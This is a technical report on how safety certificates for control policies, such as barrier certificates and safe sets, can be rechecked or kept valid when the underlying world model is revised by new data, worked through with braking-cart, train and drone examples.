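# Keeping safety certificates valid when a world model is revised by new data

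## What a safety certificate assumes about its world model

A safety certificate is a checkable proof that a machine's control policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, keeps it out of a stated list of bad situations. The proof needs a mathematical model of the world, such as equations for how a train slows down or how a drone drifts in a gust. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) lists cars, aircraft, trains and surgical robots among the systems that people have verified this way with one theorem prover. But the equations rest partly on measurements, and new measurements keep arriving after the machine goes into service. When they change the equations, the old proof is still correct for the old equations, but someone has to check whether it still shows that the machine is safe.

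*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) provides the usual vocabulary for approaches that aim to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which states or outcomes are unacceptable. The verifier checks that the system's policy meets the specification in the world model, and outputs the certificate. This scheme already works for carts and trains, but researchers disagree about how far it can be extended to very capable AI.

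The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that none of the earlier methods they reviewed gave a formal guarantee once reality violated the modelling assumptions. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a proof about the model implies safety for the physical machine only to the extent that the model is adequate. A certified machine can therefore crash even if its proof is correct. For this reason, any change to the world model because of new data, which this report calls a revision, requires a recheck to establish whether a certificate, old or repaired, holds for the revised model.

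### A cart and a wall

Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall and must not hit it. Its state consists of its distance d from the wall and its speed v. The only uncertain quantity in the world model is the cart's braking deceleration, which the model assumes is at least b m/s². At a constant deceleration b, the cart takes v/b seconds to stop and its average speed is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b) metres. The certificate covers the cart as long as d is at least v²/(2b). At 10 m/s with b = 5 m/s², the required distance is 10 metres.

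In verification work, Quesel and colleagues use the same formula for a car that has to stop before a stop sign, and Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use it for a train that has to stop before the end of its permitted track. The train controller acts only at intervals, so it may accelerate only if the remaining track covers the distance travelled during the next interval plus the stopping distance from the higher speed at the end of it. For a cart moving at 10 m/s, accelerating at 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second raises the required distance from 10 metres to 11.2.

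Data affect the certificate through b. On level ground, tyres cannot slow a vehicle by more than the friction coefficient times gravity, so b = 5 corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.5. Friction changes with the road and the weather. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) estimates it during the drive. *VLM-CASE* (2026) supports a similar approach by citing Koopman and colleagues' argument that braking capability and friction vary so much between conditions that a value fixed at design time is either unsafe or overly conservative.

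The cart can learn about its brakes by braking hard, which is also the safest thing it can do. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) uses a braking example for this reason and contrasts it with a device that heats up whenever it works. That device can find out whether it is worn only by using up thermal headroom, and a worn device has little of it. If the device stays within the headroom it would have when worn, the total evidence it can collect is limited, however long it runs. Some world models will therefore stay imprecise because the experiment that would make them more precise is too dangerous to run.

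### Safe sets and barrier certificates

A cart moving at 10 m/s one metre from the wall has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time, so "no collision so far" is too weak a condition to certify. A safe set is a set of states from which, according to the model, some controller can avoid the unsafe states for ever. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines it by two requirements: every state in the set is acceptable, and from every state in the set, some sequence of control actions keeps the system inside it. For a cart at distance d from the wall, with speed v and braking deceleration b, the states with d ≥ v²/(2b) form such a set. If the brakes deliver exactly b, it is the largest one, because full braking stops the cart in the shortest distance. The boundary of the set depends on b, so a new estimate of b moves it.

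Checking the definition directly would mean reasoning about every possible trajectory, without end. A barrier certificate gets around this with conditions on single states and single steps. It is a function B whose sign separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. *BarrierBench* (2025) credits the underlying theorem to Prajna and Jadbabaie in 2004. Time advances here in discrete steps, and f(x) stands for the state that follows x when the policy is in control. In the form that Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, use, there must be a constant λ between 0 and 1 such that:

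- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x;
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x;
- B(f(x)) ≤ λB(x) for every other state x.

The "other" states here include the initial ones, none of which may be unsafe.

Safety follows by induction. The system starts with B at or below zero. Unsafe states have B above zero, so the starting state is not unsafe and the step condition applies to it. The next value of B is then at most λ times the current value, so it is also at or below zero. The next state is therefore not unsafe either, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

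Lv and colleagues describe the step condition as preventing B from increasing, which is correct for λ = 1. With a smaller λ, a negative B can rise towards zero but cannot cross it. *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) gives the continuous-time counterpart, where an exponential bounds B along the trajectory. The induction uses the step condition only at states where B is zero or negative. The definition also requires the condition at all other states, although the safety argument doesn't use it there.

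For the cart, B = v²/(2b) − d works. Past the wall d is negative, so B is positive, and the cart may start only where B is at most zero. Suppose the policy is to brake as hard as possible. If the brakes deliver exactly b, the stopping distance and the distance to the wall shrink by the same amount in each step, so B stays constant and the step condition holds with λ = 1 and no margin.

The failure of a candidate B does not show that the system is unsafe. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) makes this point about failing to find a polynomial barrier. For discrete time, *Co-Buchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2023) proves a converse result, that every safe system has some barrier certificate. With λ = 1, one such certificate is the function that is 0 on every reachable state and 1 everywhere else, but writing it down requires the set of reachable states, which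 is unknown to begin with. So when a revision breaks a certificate, the policy may still be safe in the revised model, and a different B may prove it.

The conditions are different when the system is subject to random disturbances. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a B that is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. The probability of staying safe forever is then at least 1 − B(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state, so a start with B = 0.01 gives at least 99 per cent. The average depends on the distribution of the disturbances, so that distribution is also part of the world model. The paper's example is a drone in a warehouse whose floor plan changes over time. The drone's barrier was trained in simulation, and disturbances that the simulation left out may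 invalidate the guarantee.

### Which revisions can break a proof

A safety certificate is a claim about every behaviour the world model allows. A revision to the model can therefore invalidate the certificate only if it allows behaviour that the proof didn't cover.

Narrowing the model's bounds adds no new behaviour, so the old certificate stays valid. Suppose brake tests raise the cart's guaranteed braking rate b from 5 to 6 m/s². At 10 m/s the cart now needs only 8.3 metres to stop, so the old certificate, which requires 10, is still true but 1.7 metres more cautious than necessary. Feng and colleagues make it a design rule that tighter bounds on an unknown may only enlarge the set of states that count as safe, so that learning something never moves the train from a safe state to an unsafe one.

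An exception comes from the words "some controller" in the definition of a safe set. Narrowing the model is harmless when it rules out things the environment might do, but not when it rules out actions the controller was relying on. For example, if the data show that a steering motor reaches only half the range the model allowed, the model has fewer possible behaviours than before, yet the safe set may shrink because the controller needed the lost range to avoid danger.

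Widening is the obvious danger. If tests lower b to 4, the stopping distance from 10 m/s becomes 12.5 metres, and a cart that starts braking 10 metres from the wall, with a valid certificate for b = 5, can hit it at about 4.5 m/s. The barrier function B, written for b = 5, then rises by about 0.2 metres in the first tenth of a second, although the step condition permits no rise. Widening does not always break a proof, however. A cart that always keeps 15 metres from the wall at this speed has slack, meaning that its conditions hold with room to spare, and the weaker braking uses up only part of it.

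A shift removes some values from the plausible range and adds others. New brake pads might move the range of b from between 5 and 6 to between 4.5 and 5.5. The removed values don't affect the proof, so the recheck only has to cover the added ones, from 4.5 up to 5, which increase the required distance to 11.1 metres. Revisions to a probabilistic model that gives one exact distribution are always shifts, because there is no range to narrow and any new estimate replaces one prediction with another.

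Sometimes a new unsafe region appears while the dynamics stay the same. Lv and colleagues study this case, in which the machine's perception system reports an obstacle that was not there during training. Strictly speaking, this changes the specification, but it arrives as data about the world and has the same effect on the certificate. It affects only the condition that B be positive at unsafe states. With a crate three metres in front of the cart's wall, the state "stopped, two metres from the wall" becomes unsafe, but B is −2 there, so the certificate is no longer valid. A crate behind the wall leaves the certificate valid, because B was already positive there.

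New variables are probably the hardest to deal with, because the old B doesn't take them as inputs. Feng and colleagues give a second version of their train example in which the slope of the track varies and is unknown, so gravity adds to or subtracts from the braking. For the cart, a downhill slope of just under 6 degrees reduces the braking deceleration by about 1 m/s², from b = 5 to b = 4. Two carts with the same distance and speed, one on the flat and one on the slope, get the same value of B even when only the one on the flat can stop in time. The old proof still holds if its b was already the worst case over all slopes, but not if b was measured on level ground.

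All of this assumes that the revision improves the model, which isn't guaranteed. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of how such models fail, Yu (2026) notes that errors can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through updates. A mistaken narrowing does no harm while the old certificate stays in force, but it becomes dangerous when someone issues a new certificate to match. If the tests that gave b = 6 took place on a dry afternoon and the true figure is 5, a cart that follows the new 8.3-metre rule hits the wall at about 4 m/s, even though its proof is valid for the revised model.

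### Revising the model and retraining the policy

The function f in the step condition combines the policy's choice of action with the world's response to that action. Revising the world model or retraining the policy can therefore change f and break the step condition. The cause cannot be identified from the rise in B alone, because B rises by the same amount whether a cart's brakes have weakened to 4 m/s² or its new policy brakes at 4 m/s² for its passengers' comfort.

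In practice the model usually changes first and the policy follows. Lv and colleagues give two reasons why a system with a new obstacle is no longer safe. The certificate may fail on the new region, and the policy, which never trained against that region, can steer the system into it. Finding a new B fixes only the certificate. If the policy does steer the system into the obstacle, no B exists, and the policy has to change. Fulton and Platzer describe the equations as an assumption about how the world behaves, and the designer derives the control logic from those equations and the safety property. The cart's rule for when it may accelerate depends on b. At 10 m/s the rule requires 11.2 metres for b = 5 but 13.8 for b = 4, so the cart has to act differently as soon as the engineers accept the new figure. For b = 6 the rule would require only 9.5 metres, but the engineers can leave the policy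 alone if they accept a slower cart.

Retraining a policy is less likely to invalidate a certificate for a safe set than a barrier certificate for that particular policy. The safe-set certificate requires only that some controller can keep the system inside the set, which stays true whatever the main policy learns. Wang and colleagues describe a safety filter that uses this property by checking each action the main policy proposes and overriding those that would endanger safety. Engineers can therefore retrain the policy behind the filter without invalidating the certificate. Revising the world model can still invalidate it, because the filter's check and override both rely on the model.

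The policy also affects the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they interact with their environment, with verification running alongside the learning. A retrained policy takes such an agent to states it seldom visited before, where the model is likely to be least accurate, and data from those states can force the next revision.

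## Writing one certificate for a family of models

Engineers can write one certificate that covers many future revisions by proving the policy safe for a model family, which is a set of world models defined by a list, a range of parameters or an error bound. For the cart, they could prove safety for every braking rate b from 4 to 6 m/s² instead of for b = 5 alone. At 10 m/s, the cart would then have to keep 12.5 metres from the wall instead of 10 metres, but after each revision engineers would only need to check that the estimate of b is still between 4 and 6.

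### Why the old proof still applies

Let F(x) be the set of states that can follow state x under the certified policy in at least one model of the family. A behaviour of the family is a sequence of states that starts in an initial state, with each later state in F(x) for the state x before it. The certificate proves that no behaviour of the family reaches an unsafe state.

Suppose new data lead to a revised model in which the states that can follow x form the set G(x). Suppose G(x) lies inside F(x) for every x, and the policy, initial states and unsafe states are unchanged. Any behaviour of the revised model then starts in an old initial state and takes only steps that the family allows, so it is also a behaviour of the family, and the certificate already shows that it avoids the unsafe states. A barrier certificate also carries over. If B(y) ≤ λB(x) holds for every y in F(x), it also holds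 for every y in G(x), so the same function B proves the revised model safe.

This F allows a different model at every step. That is more cautious than necessary if b is unknown but constant, though it also covers brakes whose strength varies during a run.

A common alternative is to compare models by their reachable sets, the sets of possible outputs at each time step. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reduces safety verification to checking that these sets do not overlap the unsafe region. A model is reachset-conformant to a real system if its reachable set contains the system's at every time step. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) calls this condition necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the system.

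However, the definition assumes a sequence of inputs fixed in advance, but most policies react to measurements. Suppose a gust pushes a drone one metre to the left or right of its line. In reality the drone stays on that side until the next measurement, but in the model it swings to the other side. The possible positions are the same, one metre left or right, so the model is reachset-conformant. A policy that then moves the drone by the offset it has just measured, in the same direction, brings it back to its line in the model but doubles the offset to two metres in reality.

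*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) describes two stricter relations. Trace conformance requires the model to be able to reproduce every complete sequence of outputs, and the drone model fails this test. Simulation conformance also requires it to reproduce the underlying states, and the condition that G(x) lies inside F(x) is an example. Stricter relations carry over more properties but generally make the model more conservative.

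### Parameters, disturbance bounds and lists

A proof can keep a model parameter as a symbol, with its value filled in later. Feng and colleagues use this approach to prove a train controller safe when the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. If the strongest braking command is B, the train can slow down at a rate of at least θmin·B − φmax, where θmin is a lower bound on θ and φmax an upper bound on φ. With B = 5, θmin = 0.9 and φmax = 0.5, this rate is 4 m/s². If measurements then raise θmin to 0.96 and lower φmax to 0.1, the rate rises to 4.7 m/s², and the stopping distance from 10 m/s falls from 12.5 to 10.6 metres. The proof needs no change because it holds for all bounds that give a positive braking rate. However, it covers only models of this form, which may exclude brakes that fade as they heat up.

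A disturbance bound can cover an error whose cause is unknown. The model keeps its nominal equations and adds an unknown term of limited size at each step, which can stand for a slope, a headwind or worn brakes. Lützow and colleagues fit such bounds to recorded runs. They take the nominal equations as given and solve a linear programme to make the reachable sets as small as possible while still covering every recorded run. They also bound the probability that a new run falls outside the model.

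The weakness of a disturbance bound is that it lets the error take any value within the bound at every step, so a small error now doesn't rule out a larger one later. If the uncertainty is instead in a constant parameter, one good brake test narrows the parameter's possible values for the rest of the run.

A finite list can hold models whose equations have little in common. In an example from Fulton and Platzer, a robot must avoid an obstacle that may stand still, move in a straight line or move sinusoidally. But if a list contains only the exact values b = 4, 5 and 6, a measured value of 4.5 contradicts all three, even though a cart that can stop with b = 4 can also stop with b = 4.5. For a parameter that varies continuously, Fulton and Platzer suggest either discretising its range or adding a procedure that identifies its value.

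Probabilistic models and neural networks have their own kinds of family, such as intervals of transition probabilities and regions of network weights.

### Model update learning

Fulton and Platzer's method, model update learning, starts with a finite list of models and shortens it while the system runs. Each model comes with a proof that its control rules keep the system safe if its equations are right. It also has two runtime tests, which the theorem prover KeYmaera X can generate. The controller monitor takes a state and an action, and accepts the action only if the model's control rules allow it there. The model monitor takes a state, an action and the state that followed, and accepts the transition only if the model's equations allow it. At each step the algorithm does the following:

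1. Remove every model whose model monitor rejects the last transition.
2. Collect the actions that the controller monitors of all remaining models accept.
3. Let the learning algorithm choose one of these actions, carry it out, and pass the new state and the reward back to the learning algorithm.

Suppose the list contains the cart's model with b = 4, 5 and 6, the true value is 5, and the cart is 13 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. To accelerate at 1 m/s² for the next tenth of a second, the rule requires 11.2 metres with b = 5 and 9.5 with b = 6, but 13.8 with b = 4, so the cart is not allowed to accelerate. It brakes, and after a tenth of a second its speed is 9.5 m/s. The models with b = 4 and b = 6 predicted 9.6 and 9.4, so the algorithm removes them. With only b = 5 left, the cart needs 10.2 metres to accelerate from its new speed and has 12.0, so it is allowed to accelerate.

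The safety theorem assumes that the initial list contains an accurate model, m*. Accurate here means that m* has a valid safety proof and that, whenever the system takes an action that the control rules of m* allow, the world responds in a way that the equations of m* allow. Under this assumption, every state the system reaches is safe.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the system started in a state that m* covers, every step so far was one that m* allows, and m* is still on the list. The next action must pass the controller monitor of every remaining model, including m*. The world then responds as the equations of m* allow. The safety proof of m* therefore still covers the run, so the new state is safe. The model monitor of m* accepts the transition, so m* stays on the list and the argument repeats. Fulton and Platzer state a weaker induction hypothesis, that the current state is safe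 and m* is on the list. This hypothesis alone would not be enough, since an acceptable state can lie outside every safe set, but their conditions on each step supply the stronger version.

Model update learning was tested in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to that of the car in front. An unknown factor, redrawn for each of 1,000 training episodes, multiplied the relative acceleration. The baseline was the single-model method of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018). When an agent using this method detects a violation of its model, it gives up efficiency and tries to learn its way back to states that the model describes, with no guarantee of safety in the meantime. Model update learning had no crashes and earned more reward than the baseline, which had 204 crashes. The experiments assumed that the true model was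 on the list, so they do not show what happens when it is missing.

An active variant is meant to shorten the list faster. Each model also predicts the next state, and at a rate the designer sets, the algorithm chooses a safe action whose outcome will contradict one of the models. If, for every wrong model, each state has an action that is safe in all models and distinguishes it from m*, then the probability that a wrong model is still on the list tends to zero.

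An experiment that eliminates one model can still leave the system unable to tell the remaining ones apart. In Fulton and Platzer's counterexample, the system can set a variable x to 0 or 1, but only once. Afterwards x stays constant, grows by 5 per unit of time, or grows at a rate equal to x. If x in fact stays constant, setting it to 0 eliminates the growth by 5, but the other two models both predict that x will stay at 0, and the system cannot set x again. Setting it to 1 could have separated all three. In other cases the informative experiment is too dangerous, as with Saligrama's heating device.

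### When the list is wrong or its models disagree

The theorem does not apply to a list without an accurate model, and observations may not contradict such a list until they test what its models get wrong. Suppose the cart's true braking rate is 3 m/s² and the list again contains 4, 5 and 6. While the cart coasts, the data contain no information about its brakes, so all three models fit. The model with b = 4 lets the cart coast until it is about 13 metres from the wall. When it finally brakes, data from the first tenth of a second contradict every model, but the cart needs 16.7 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 4.7 m/s.

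The published algorithm could also crash a cart that still has room to stop. Suppose the list is the same, the true braking rate is 4.5 m/s², and the cart is 13 metres from the wall, moving at 10 m/s. After braking for a tenth of a second, it has slowed to 9.55 m/s and needs 10.1 metres to stop, with 12.0 metres left. The models predicted speeds of 9.6, 9.5 and 9.4 m/s, so the algorithm removes all three. In Fulton and Platzer's listing, an action is available if it is safe for every model m in the current list M. M is now empty, so every action meets this condition, including full acceleration towards the wall.

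This doesn't refute the theorem, because an accurate model never leaves the list. But a program that follows the listing literally imposes no restrictions once it has no valid model left. An implementation therefore needs to check first whether the list is empty and, if so, hand over to a fallback controller, which is simpler and has its own safety argument.

An accurate model can also be eliminated by mistake. Fulton and Platzer define a model monitor so that if it accepts a transition, the equations allow that transition. The induction also needs the converse, that the monitor accepts every transition the equations allow. KeYmaera X's generator proves either an implication or an equivalence between model and monitor, and the theorem seems to need the equivalence. Sensor noise could also break the induction, since one bad speed reading could eliminate the true model.

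The method also requires every state to have at least one action that all remaining models allow. For example, a cart may be too close to a pedestrian to stop. In one remaining model the pedestrian steps left, and in the other, right. Each model has a safe action, swerving the other way, but no action is safe in both, so the algorithm has nothing to choose from. A single policy has to be safe in every model in the family, so having a different safe policy for each model is not enough.

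With a symbolic parameter, engineers can check before deployment whether the controller has at least one permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant and the bounds. Feng and colleagues' framework generates this condition as a proof obligation. For their trains, full braking is always permitted in these states.

Removing a model for good makes sense only while the true model stays the same. In another of Fulton and Platzer's simulations, a car crosses an intersection with another car in it and then must avoid a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The algorithm restores the full list of models when the car moves to the next task. This preserves safety if every state in which one task can end is a safe starting state for the next.

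### What a wide family costs

A system with a family certificate has to act as if the worst model in the family were true. When the cart is moving at 10 m/s, lowering the minimum braking deceleration b from 4 to 2 m/s² doubles the distance it has to keep, from 12.5 to 25 metres, and a minimum of 1 m/s² raises it to 50 metres. If the range of b extends down to zero, no distance is enough.

Feng and colleagues measured this drawback in simulation. They trained agents with no safety filter, with a filter that kept its initial wide bounds, and with a filter that tightened its bounds during operation. The scores below are average rewards after training, and the last column gives the average number of crashes during training without a filter.

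| Task | No filter | Wide bounds | Tightening bounds | Crashes without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

There were no crashes with either filter, in training or afterwards. The difference between the two middle columns is therefore reward lost to caution that turned out to be unnecessary. The loss was largest for the robot, which has to find a bridge whose position it doesn't know. With its initial bounds, it could not rule out that any given crossing point led into the river, and it never learned to cross. With tightening bounds, it learned to walk up to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank to the bridge. On the hill, some reward was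 lost even with the tightening filter, 7.0 against 8.3.

### Narrowing the family during operation

The train tightens its bounds using noisy measurements, and averaging n equally good ones reduces the margin for noise by a factor of √n. In Feng and colleagues' version with an unknown slope, however, a measurement becomes less useful as the train moves away from where it took the measurement. They assume that the slope's effect on acceleration changes by at most k per metre, so a measurement from 10 metres back needs an extra margin of 10k. As the train moves on, its bound loosens again at a rate of k times the train's speed. The proof accounts for this loosening from the start, so the certificate stays valid even if the family widens again.

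A tighter bound may be wrong if the noise was unusually large. The filter therefore has an error budget, which limits the total probability of a false guarantee, and each new bound uses a small part of it. In most of the experiments the budget was one in ten million per episode. Once the budget is used up, the filter stops deriving new bounds from noisy data, but the existing guarantee remains. The agent decides when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must do so without seeing their values. Otherwise it could pick the most favourable measurements and get a bound that is too optimistic.

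*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) narrows a family of models when even the form of the equations is unknown. The family contains every function that lies within the confidence band around the current estimate and within all earlier bands, so it can only shrink. The system starts in a known safe set and carries out a plan only if, for every function in the family, the plan respects the constraints and ends in the safe set.

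Among these plans, the system looks for one that, according to at least one function in the family, leads to a state where the band is still wide. If the system reaches that state, it measures something new. If it ends up far from that state, the predictions must have been imprecise somewhere along the way, and the data from the trip show where. The family shrinks in either case, and the system never has to take an action that is unsafe under any remaining model.

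Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with a probability as high as the designer chooses, the system never violates its constraints and finishes exploring after a finite number of plans. Its final policy is close to the best one it can find by safe exploration, which excludes safe policies that it could reach only through unsafe ones. In simulations of a drone and a racing car, their algorithm performed worse than a controller that knew the true equations, but its accumulated shortfall was about a tenth of the shortfall of two baselines, one that never learned and one that explored before pursuing its task.

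The guarantee depends on prior knowledge, including a limit on the noise, a bound on how irregular the true function is, and the initial safe set. *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design* (2026) notes that safe online learning methods often need to know safe trajectories, policies or final states in advance. Given such knowledge, learning can enlarge the safe set, which in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) expands as uncertainty about the model falls. The algorithm in *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) doesn't need to learn everything and stops exploring once its performance is close to that of a controller that knows the true parameters.

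Strict safety requirements can leave much of the family unexplored. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) start with one or more control sequences known to be safe and add others as the estimates improve. They simulated a vehicle with random disturbances and let the method choose 1,000 experiments. In one setting, each experiment needed an estimated probability of at least 90 per cent of staying safe and of ending near the start. The method then tried only a narrow range of controls, and its predictions of how safe other controls were had a mean squared error of 0.70. With a threshold of 50 per cent the error was 0.37, and with no threshold it was 0.002. The error of 0.70 is very large for a probability, and probably arises because the estimates default to zero where the method has no data, so it keeps rejecting many safe controls.

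## Deciding whether new data has invalidated the certificate

After a revision, engineers whose certificate covers a family of models only need to check whether the revised model still belongs to that family. If it doesn't, or if the certificate covers a single model, they need to check whether the data still support the certified model and whether the old proof holds for the revised one.

Whether the data contradict the certified model and whether the proof still holds are separate questions. Suppose the certified model gives the cart a braking rate of 5.3 m/s², while the barrier function B = v²/(2b) − d uses b = 5 to be cautious. If tests show that the true rate is 5.1, the model is wrong but the proof still holds, because the brakes are stronger than B assumes. If instead the brakes wear down to 4 m/s² while the cart is coasting, none of its data contradict the model, but the proof no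 longer applies to the real cart.

### The slack test

A quick way to find out whether the old proof holds in a revised model is to compare how far the model has moved with how much room the proof has. Of the three barrier conditions, only the step condition involves the dynamics. Suppose it holds with slack s, so that B(f(x)) ≤ λB(x) − s for every state x that is not unsafe. Suppose also that B has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that its values at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. Finally, suppose the revised dynamics g never put the next state further than e from where f puts it. Then

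B(g(x)) ≤ B(f(x)) + Le ≤ λB(x) − s + Le.

If Le ≤ s, the right-hand side is at most λB(x), so the same B proves the revised model safe. Since f and g both include the policy, the test also works for a retrained policy. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same inequality to transfer certificates from a compressed model of a system to the full system. A model error of γ makes a certificate miss its condition by at most Lγ.

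If the slack s is 0.06 and L = 2, a revision that moves the next state by at most 0.02 uses at most 0.04 of the slack, so it passes. A second revision of 0.02 in the same direction puts the model 0.04 away from the certified one, which would require 0.08 of slack, so it fails. If the second revision instead reverses the first, the distance returns to zero and the full slack is available again. Engineers have to measure the distance from the certified model because the slack was calculated for that model. If they compared each revision only with the previous one, every step of 0.02 would pass and the model could drift without limit.

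These numbers fit the cart at 10 m/s with steps of 0.1 seconds, if the distance between two states is the difference in position in metres plus the difference in speed in metres per second. At speeds up to 10 m/s, B changes by at most 2 for each m/s and by 1 for each metre, so L = 2. With certified brakes of 5.3 m/s², B falls by about 0.06 in one step. Weakening the brakes by just under 0.2 m/s² moves the next state by 0.02. One such loss leaves a braking rate of about 5.1 m/s², but a second leaves 4.9, which is below the 5 m/s² used in B. At lower speeds the cart has less slack, but the same loss of braking also changes B less, so engineers should compare the slack with the change in B at each state.

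### Measuring the slack and the change

A verifier may check the step condition only on a grid of states. Lv and colleagues prove that this is enough if the condition holds at every grid point with a margin that covers the states in between. Only the margin beyond that counts as slack. Suppose L = 2, λ = 0.9 and f stretches distances by a factor of at most 1.1. Then B(f(x)) − λB(x) changes by at most 2 × (1.1 + 0.9) = 4 per unit of distance. If every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, covering the states in between takes a margin of 0.04, so a condition that holds by 0.10 at the grid points has a slack of 0.06.

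The change e is the largest difference between the two models over all states. It is harder to bound when one of them is a simulator whose equations are unknown. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) fits a function to the differences at sampled states and adds a Lipschitz constant times the distance to the nearest sample. With a constant of 0.5 and a sample within 0.01 of every state, this adds 0.005. The constant may be estimated from data, and the bound can fail if the estimate is too low.

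For simulators with random behaviour, *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the difference between the simulator's average next state and the model's. The bound holds with a stated probability, so a slack test that uses it is no more certain than the bound.

Another option is to build the margin into the barrier. In *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026) start with a barrier for a simple model and transfer it to a second system by subtracting a margin that grows with the mismatch between corresponding states. They demonstrate this by transferring a certificate from a point-mass model to the full dynamics of a quadrotor. The two models can have different variables, which could help when a revision adds one. However, the method requires the effect of the mismatch to be zero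 when the states correspond exactly, so it would not cover a constant loss of braking.

### What a failed slack test means

A failed slack test shows that the certificate needs a recheck, not that the system is unsafe. One reason is that the test does not account for the direction of the change. If the cart's braking improves from 5.3 to 5.7 m/s², the next state moves by about 0.04 and the test fails, although the cart now stops sooner.

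The old barrier may also have a reserve that the test doesn't count, which is the amount by which B exceeds zero at unsafe states. Lv and colleagues require a set reserve at new unsafe states when they repair a certificate. Suppose B is at least 0.25 at every unsafe state, λ is 0.9, and Le exceeds s by 0.02. B can then rise above zero but never above 0.2, because from any value up to 0.2 the next value is at most 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.2. The system stays safe because B never reaches 0.25. This argument needs the step condition to hold at states where B is positive, which the original safety proof didn't require. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the continuous-time version, in which the reserve lost is Lγ divided by the rate constant in the barrier condition.

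If the old barrier has no such reserve, a different one may. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, 2020) shows that, under mild technical conditions, if a system stays safe under every disturbance up to some size δ, then for any chosen size below δ it has a barrier that remains valid under every disturbance up to that size. But building this barrier requires the set of reachable states, as with the converse result for discrete time.

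### Posterior confidence in the certified model

The slack test needs a revised model, and until there is one, the system must rely on its measurements alone. A logical model monitor accepts or rejects each transition outright. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) instead calculates the probability that the certified model is still right at the current state.

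Their model has a known part and an unknown disturbance that depends on the state. They describe the disturbance with a Gaussian process, which gives a mean and a standard deviation for every state. The standard deviation is smaller near earlier measurements. The mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations is a 95 per cent bound on the disturbance.

From this bound they compute a safe set by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats control as a game against the worst disturbance the bound allows. Each state has a value V, the smallest margin to the constraints over all future time if the controller acts optimally against that disturbance. The safe set contains the states with V ≥ 0. Inside it, a learning controller can take any action. At the edge, a safe controller takes over and picks the action that raises V the most under the worst disturbance.

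New data should lead to a new bound and a new safe set, but recomputing them is slow. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the computation required on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables require 10,000 points and six require a trillion. Faster recomputation helps, but Fisac and colleagues still expect an update to take seconds or minutes, and sometimes to require offline work.

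Between updates, one method keeps the old bound and safe set but adds each new measurement to the Gaussian process. It then calculates the probability, given all the data so far, that the disturbance at the current state lies within the old bound. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over, even when the state is in the middle of the safe set.

For example, suppose the disturbance at some state had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² when the engineers computed the safe set. The 95 per cent bound is then ±0.98 m/s². New measurements move the mean to 0.8 and reduce the standard deviation to 0.3. The upper edge of the bound is now 0.18 above the mean, or 0.6 standard deviations, so a normally distributed disturbance lies below it with probability 0.73. The lower edge is almost six standard deviations away and makes almost no difference. Confidence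 has fallen from 0.95 to 0.73, and the safe controller would take over if the threshold were 0.8. If the mean had moved only to 0.3, confidence would have risen to 0.99.

When the local confidence is 0.73, the safe controller has at least a 0.73 probability of keeping V from falling at that moment. The true probability is usually higher because some disturbances outside the bound push the system away from danger.

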